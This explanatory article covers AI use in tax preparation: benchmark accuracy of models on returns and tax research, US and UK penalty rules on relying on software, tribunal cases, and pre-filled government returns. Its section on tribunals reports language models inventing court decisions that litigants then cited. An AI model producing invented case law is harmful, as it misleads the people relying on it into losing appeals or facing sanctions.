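When a taxpayer uses AI to prepare her own return, she usually answers for its mistakes. The IRS's *Dirty Dozen tax scams for 2026* says, in its warning about preparers who refuse to sign the returns they prepare, that the taxpayer is legally responsible for what she files. In the UK, she declares that the return is correct and complete to the best of her knowledge, and neither rule depends on which tool she used.

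CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* reports a poll by the software company Adobe in which about 26% of people were using AI for their 2025 US returns, up from 11% a year earlier.

### How accurately models calculate a return

The best-known test, *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), comes from Column Tax, a US tax software company. It tested models on fairly simple federal returns for 51 invented taxpayers. The models received every figure they needed and only had to calculate the main form. Under the strict rule, a return counted as correct if every checked line matched exactly. A lenient rule allowed each line to be off by up to $5.

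Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, getting 81% of lines right but only 32% of whole returns, or 52% under the lenient rule. Many of the small errors arose because the models often calculated tax from the percentage rates, while the IRS requires people with taxable income below $100,000 to look it up in a table. On an income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 gave $2,789 where the table gives $2,792. In more serious errors, models wrongly decided who qualified for a tax credit, and one used the wrong poverty level and invented line numbers for a health insurance form. The models also gave different answers when asked the same question again.

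Column Tax sells conventional tax software, so it benefits from the conclusion that taxpayers still need such software. But it published its cases, and other researchers have since used them. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, ran newer models on returns for the 2025 tax year.

| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: lines correct | 83.2% | 83.6% | 83.5% |
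| Model alone: whole returns correct | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| Model with web search: whole returns correct | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Program written by the model in one attempt: whole returns correct | 95% | 52.5% | 55% |
| Program after repairs (better of two methods): whole returns correct | 100% | 95% | 92.5% |

Mistakes cluster in some returns and leave others with no errors, because one wrong credit makes every later line that depends on it wrong. If mistakes on each line were independent, a model that gets 83% of lines right would complete only about 2% of 20-line returns without an error (0.83 multiplied by itself 20 times). Because of clustering, the real figure is much higher. Han and colleagues also found, in an older model, that errors became more common as the chain of calculations got longer.

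The last two rows of the table show a different use of AI. The model uses the official instructions to turn each line of the tax forms into a small piece of code. The researchers run the code on sample returns with known answers, and the model rewrites any code that gives a wrong result. They then freeze the program and test it on returns it has never processed. The finished program is a rule-based system, so an expert can read the rule behind any figure. Jurayj and colleagues got their cheapest results similarly, by having a model write a logic program.

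The 100% score calls for some caution. The paper describes a set of 51 returns, but the percentages for models working alone are consistent with 50 returns and those for the programs with 40, so the two groups may not have been tested on the same returns. The test cases also exercised only about 73% of the branches in the tax forms, so a mistake in any other branch would not have affected the score. Conventional programs have such mistakes too. When Han and colleagues compared 50 pieces of AI-written code with a reference program, they found seven differences, one of which was an error in the reference program.

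Real taxpayers seldom supply every relevant fact, which makes the task harder. In *TaxLab*, a test from Columbia University's DAPLab, the AI has to notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question. An accountant reviewed all 55 invented cases. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right most often, in 81.8% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with every checked field right, at 64.0%, so a return can show the correct refund and still contain other errors. The *TaxLab* paper is still under review.

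Chatbots did worse in a New York Times test using eight fictional taxpayers, described in PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing*. Even with all the necessary forms, four chatbots miscalculated the refund or the tax due by more than $2,000 on average. They improved only after receiving detailed instructions on where each figure belonged, according to Futurism's *Using AI to Do Your Taxes Is Likely to Backfire Spectacularly*, and a taxpayer who could write those instructions would have little need for a chatbot.

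A single correct answer is also weak evidence that the next one will be correct. Rivet, a tax software company, claims in *TaxBench* that GPT-5.5 answered about 73% of the benchmark's calculation questions correctly in one attempt, but only about 21% correctly in all five attempts. Nobody seems to have checked those figures independently, though Column Tax found the same kind of inconsistency.

### Tax research

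Advisers mostly need answers to legal questions. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, contains 193 research questions, mostly on US corporate tax. Tax professionals wrote each question and a list of the points its answer must cover, about 24 on average. Another language model grades the answers, which adds some uncertainty to the scores.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 77.64% with partial credit, but only 95 of its 193 answers (49.22%) covered every required point. An adviser who sent those answers straight to clients would leave out a required point about half the time. The models were best at calculations and weakest at preparing forms and at disputes, where they had to work out which rules and rulings applied.

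All of these tests use US law. *SteuerLLM* (2026) used German university exams and reports that specialised training mattered more than a model's size alone. *TaxPraBen* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled Chinese tax terms and policies better than other models. British taxpayers therefore shouldn't assume that a model with a high score on US tests will do as well on their returns.

### Relying on software or AI in the United States

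A US taxpayer who underpays through negligence can owe a 20% penalty. *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties*, from Current Federal Tax Developments, explains that she can avoid it by showing reasonable cause and good faith. Relying on a professional often qualifies. Under the Tax Court's test from *Neonatology Associates* (2000), the adviser must have been competent, and the taxpayer must have supplied all the necessary information and relied on the advice in good faith. Federal Tax Procedure (2026) describes a recent case in which the Georges avoided penalties because they had reasonably relied on alliantgroup, a firm that specialises in research credits.

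Taxpayers have had much less success blaming software. In *Bunney* (2000), the Tax Court said that tax software is only as good as the information people put into it. A taxpayer called Olsen escaped a penalty in 2011 for an isolated mistake in entering figures into a program, because it was an honest mistake made while trying to get his return right. His case therefore doesn't help someone who simply accepted a program's answer.

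No published decision seems to have cancelled a penalty yet because of bad advice from AI. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent body within the IRS, warned taxpayers not to rely solely on AI-generated advice. The law firm Wood LLP takes this to mean that unchecked AI advice is unlikely to excuse a penalty. That seems right, because a chatbot has no professional licence and usually comes with a warning to check its answers. A taxpayer would have a better argument if she had checked the answer against IRS guidance and the guidance was ambiguous.

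Paid preparers have their own duties under Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for people who represent taxpayers before the IRS. The IRS office that enforces these rules issued guidelines on AI in June 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* reports that the office wants AI to support professional judgement, not replace it. Larry's Tax Law quotes the office's warning that blind reliance on AI may be unreasonable. Similarly, under the American Institute of CPAs' standards, members may reasonably rely on tools but remain responsible for the work.

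### Relying on software or AI in the United Kingdom

UK penalties for errors depend on whether the taxpayer took reasonable care. Under its guidance, HMRC judges this by the person's abilities and circumstances, so it expects more from a large company than from someone filling in her first return. When an agent makes the mistake, the taxpayer owes no penalty if she can show that she took reasonable care to avoid it.

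In 2012, the First-tier Tribunal cancelled a penalty against John Hanson, whose long-standing accountant had wrongly claimed a relief from capital gains tax for him. The tribunal did so because Hanson had reasonably relied on expert advice. He still had to pay the tax.

Software presumably can't be an agent in this sense, since it isn't a person, so a tribunal would probably treat its mistake as the taxpayer's own and ask whether the taxpayer took reasonable care in trusting it. Someone whose established tax program contained a hidden calculation error has a fairly good defence. Typing one vague question into a general chatbot and copying the reply into a return is harder to defend. A taxpayer who wants to rely on this defence should keep the question, the answer and a note of what she checked.

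UK advisers follow *Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation*, a code that the main accountancy and tax bodies share. It requires advisers to act with competence and due care, and to base any tax planning on a realistic assessment of the facts and a credible view of the law. An adviser can't know whether her view of the law is credible if she hasn't read the cases her software cites.

### Invented cases in tax tribunals

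Language models sometimes invent court decisions, including names and page numbers. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a woman appealed against a penalty of about £3,265 for not telling HMRC that she owed capital gains tax. She supplied nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had supposedly won. None existed, and the tribunal concluded that AI had generated them. It accepted that she hadn't known they were fake, and her appeal failed for other reasons.

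The Upper Tribunal was fairly lenient about the invented decisions cited in *HMRC v Gunnarsson* (2025) because Gunnarsson was representing himself without legal training. Professionals can expect harsher treatment. In *Ayinde* (2025), which was not a tax case, the High Court warned that lawyers who cite fake cases risk referral to their regulator and even contempt proceedings.

*A recipe for sanctions*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes what appears to be the first such case in the US Tax Court. Peter Clinco was disputing an IRS finding that his restaurant had underreported its receipts by more than $2.2 million. His lawyer argued that the IRS notice was invalid without a handwritten signature and cited four cases, three of which seemed to be made up. The IRS pointed this out, but the lawyer didn't correct the brief and later cited one of the three again. The judge upheld the IRS's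 findings and warned that fictitious case law is "a recipe for sanctions", but imposed none.

Opening the cited pages would have exposed all three invented cases, because those pages belonged to other cases. In *Zzaman v HMRC* (2025), however, a man used AI to help prepare his appeal against a charge on child benefit, and the cases he cited were real but didn't support his arguments. An adviser therefore has to read enough of each decision to see what the court decided.

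### Four decisions for taxpayers and advisers

The grading procedure also works for taxpayers if the taxpayer or her adviser takes the official's place in each mode. The table's examples are from the UK.

| Decision | Example | Grade | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorise a £60 expense | A freelance designer buys printer ink | 1 | Automatic |
| Claim a standard relief | A couple claims Marriage Allowance, worth up to £252 a year | 2 | Automatic with referral |
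| Take a disputed position | A landlord deducts £12,000 of building work as repairs | 3 | AI recommends |
| Make an election that nobody can revoke | An employee chooses how the tax system treats her shares | 4 | Human decides |

At 20% income tax and 6% National Insurance, the designer's £60 ink expense changes her bill by £15.60. Five minutes of an accountant's time at £120 an hour would cost £10, so checking every item makes little sense. She should still check each category's yearly total and a sample of entries, because software that files one supplier wrongly will probably do so every month.

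Marriage Allowance is a standard relief that lets someone with an income below £12,570 transfer part of their tax-free allowance to a spouse who pays the basic rate. Software can compare the two incomes, but its records may not show that the couple divorced in May. It should claim the relief when the records show that every condition is met, and ask when they leave a condition in doubt. The saving is slightly more than a week's income for a person on £12,000 a year, which makes this grade 2, and a couple who missed the relief can usually claim it for the previous four years.

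A landlord can deduct repairs from rental income but not improvements, and people often disagree about which a new kitchen is. A landlord taxed at 40% who wrongly deducts £12,000 underpays £4,800 in tax and can be charged a penalty of up to £1,440 for carelessness. AI can suggest how to treat the expense and find cases on both sides. The adviser should form her own view before reading the suggestion, then read the cases and decide whether to explain the treatment on the return.

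Even if the adviser correctly puts the chance of success at 70%, only the landlord can decide whether to accept a 30% chance of losing. Some people would rather pay £4,800 than spend two years arguing with HMRC.

### An irrevocable election over £80

Suppose a UK employer gives an employee shares that she can't freely sell. They are worth £800 with the restriction and £1,000 without it. She normally pays income tax on £800, which leaves one-fifth of the value untaxed for now. She and her employer have 14 days from when she gets the shares to elect to have the full £1,000 taxed immediately. At a 40% tax rate, the election costs her another £80, and they can't revoke it.

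If the shares are worth £50,000 when the restriction ends, an employee who didn't elect owes income tax on one-fifth of that (£10,000), which comes to £4,000. If she did elect, the £10,000 is taxed as part of her capital gain when she sells, and the tax on it at 24% is £2,400. The election saves her £1,600, but if the company fails, she has lost £80.

The formula for referring cases to a person gives a misleading answer here if L, the loss from a wrong decision, is set at only £80. With a £40 review and a 3% human error rate, the software would refer a case only if its own chance of error were above 53%, so it would nearly always decide. With a loss of £1,600, that threshold falls to 5.5%. The right value of L depends on how long the taxpayer expects to stay, whether she thinks the company will grow and whether she can spare the money this month, none of which is in her tax records.

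Checking samples afterwards doesn't help, because an adviser who discovers a wrong election in March can't undo it. The grading procedure therefore treats the election as grade 4, even though the immediate cost is small.

Missing the election deadline is irreversible, like the election itself, so the system should alert the employee on the first day, prepare the form and show her what happens if the shares rise or fall. She and her employer should then make the choice themselves, even if most employees in this position should elect and software that always did so would make fewer mistakes than people who forget the deadline. The US equivalent, the section 83(b) election, has a 30-day limit and also generally can't be revoked without the IRS's consent.

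### Pre-filled and automatic returns

In some countries, the tax authority prepares the return. The South African Revenue Service (SARS) collects figures from employers, banks, medical schemes and retirement funds, calculates the tax and sends the taxpayer an assessment. If she agrees, she doesn't have to do anything, and SARS pays any refund. If she disagrees, she files a return before the season's deadline. SARS assessed more than five million people this way in 2025.

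The assessment is legally an estimate, and the taxpayer is excused from filing only if it is complete and correct. Someone who also rents out a room therefore has to notice that the assessment omits the rent and tell SARS.

Canada has so far asked taxpayers to do more. Its SimpleFile service invites people with low incomes and simple tax situations to answer a few questions, and the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) completes the return. The government's 2025 budget proposed that the CRA also file returns for some low-income people who haven't filed. The CRA would first send them its figures, and they would have 90 days to correct the figures or opt out. If they did neither, the CRA could file. The main aim is to pay them benefits that they miss by not filing.

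According to a tax lawyer's article on Mondaq, the target for the first large-scale rollout is 2027, and the projection for 2029 is about 5.5 million people. The article also cites an April 2026 estimate by Alexandre Laurin of the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, that only about one-third of returns are simple enough for the CRA to complete from data it already holds. Canadians file roughly 30 million returns a year, so that is about 10 million returns, nearly twice the 5.5 million projected for 2029. The Taxpayers' Ombudsperson wants the government to include everyone with simple affairs, whatever their income.

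Pre-filling can still help with the other two-thirds. The CRA can enter a shopkeeper's bank interest, for example, and leave her to add the shop's profit. The danger is that a half-finished return looks finished, and automation bias makes missing entries easy to overlook.

### Whether silence is a decision

A taxpayer who checks an automatic assessment against her payslips and does nothing has made a decision, and so has one who notices a missing deduction but decides £12 isn't worth claiming. Another may never have opened the message, and the authority's records look the same for all three. Since the authority can't show that anyone judged the case, it should treat an unanswered assessment as an automatic decision by its software. An objection from the taxpayer serves as the referral.

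There are good arguments for accepting silence anyway. If everyone had to confirm, many of the people Canada wants to reach would again receive nothing, and most of them would only be confirming figures that were already right. Accepting silence is reasonable when the figures come from employers and banks, a mistake would be minor, and the person can correct it years later. Canadians can normally ask for changes to the past ten years' returns.

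The authority still needs to find out what people who don't respond have missed, because its own data can't show deductions that nobody claimed. Suppose a million people don't respond. The authority phones a random 1,000 of them, goes through the figures with them and finds that 40 missed a relief worth £150 on average. Across the whole group, about 40,000 people would be losing a total of about £6 million. The authority could then add one direct question to the message, such as whether the person paid for her own medical treatment.

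A tax authority shouldn't treat a taxpayer's silence as agreement on anything that depends on facts the authority doesn't have. This means it shouldn't take silence as giving up a valuable relief, accepting a disputed treatment or making an irrevocable election. It should also be lenient with penalties when a taxpayer didn't respond. Unlike someone who signed a false return, a woman who ignored a message hasn't told HMRC anything untrue. She may have trusted HMRC to know about her second job, particularly if her employer had reported it.
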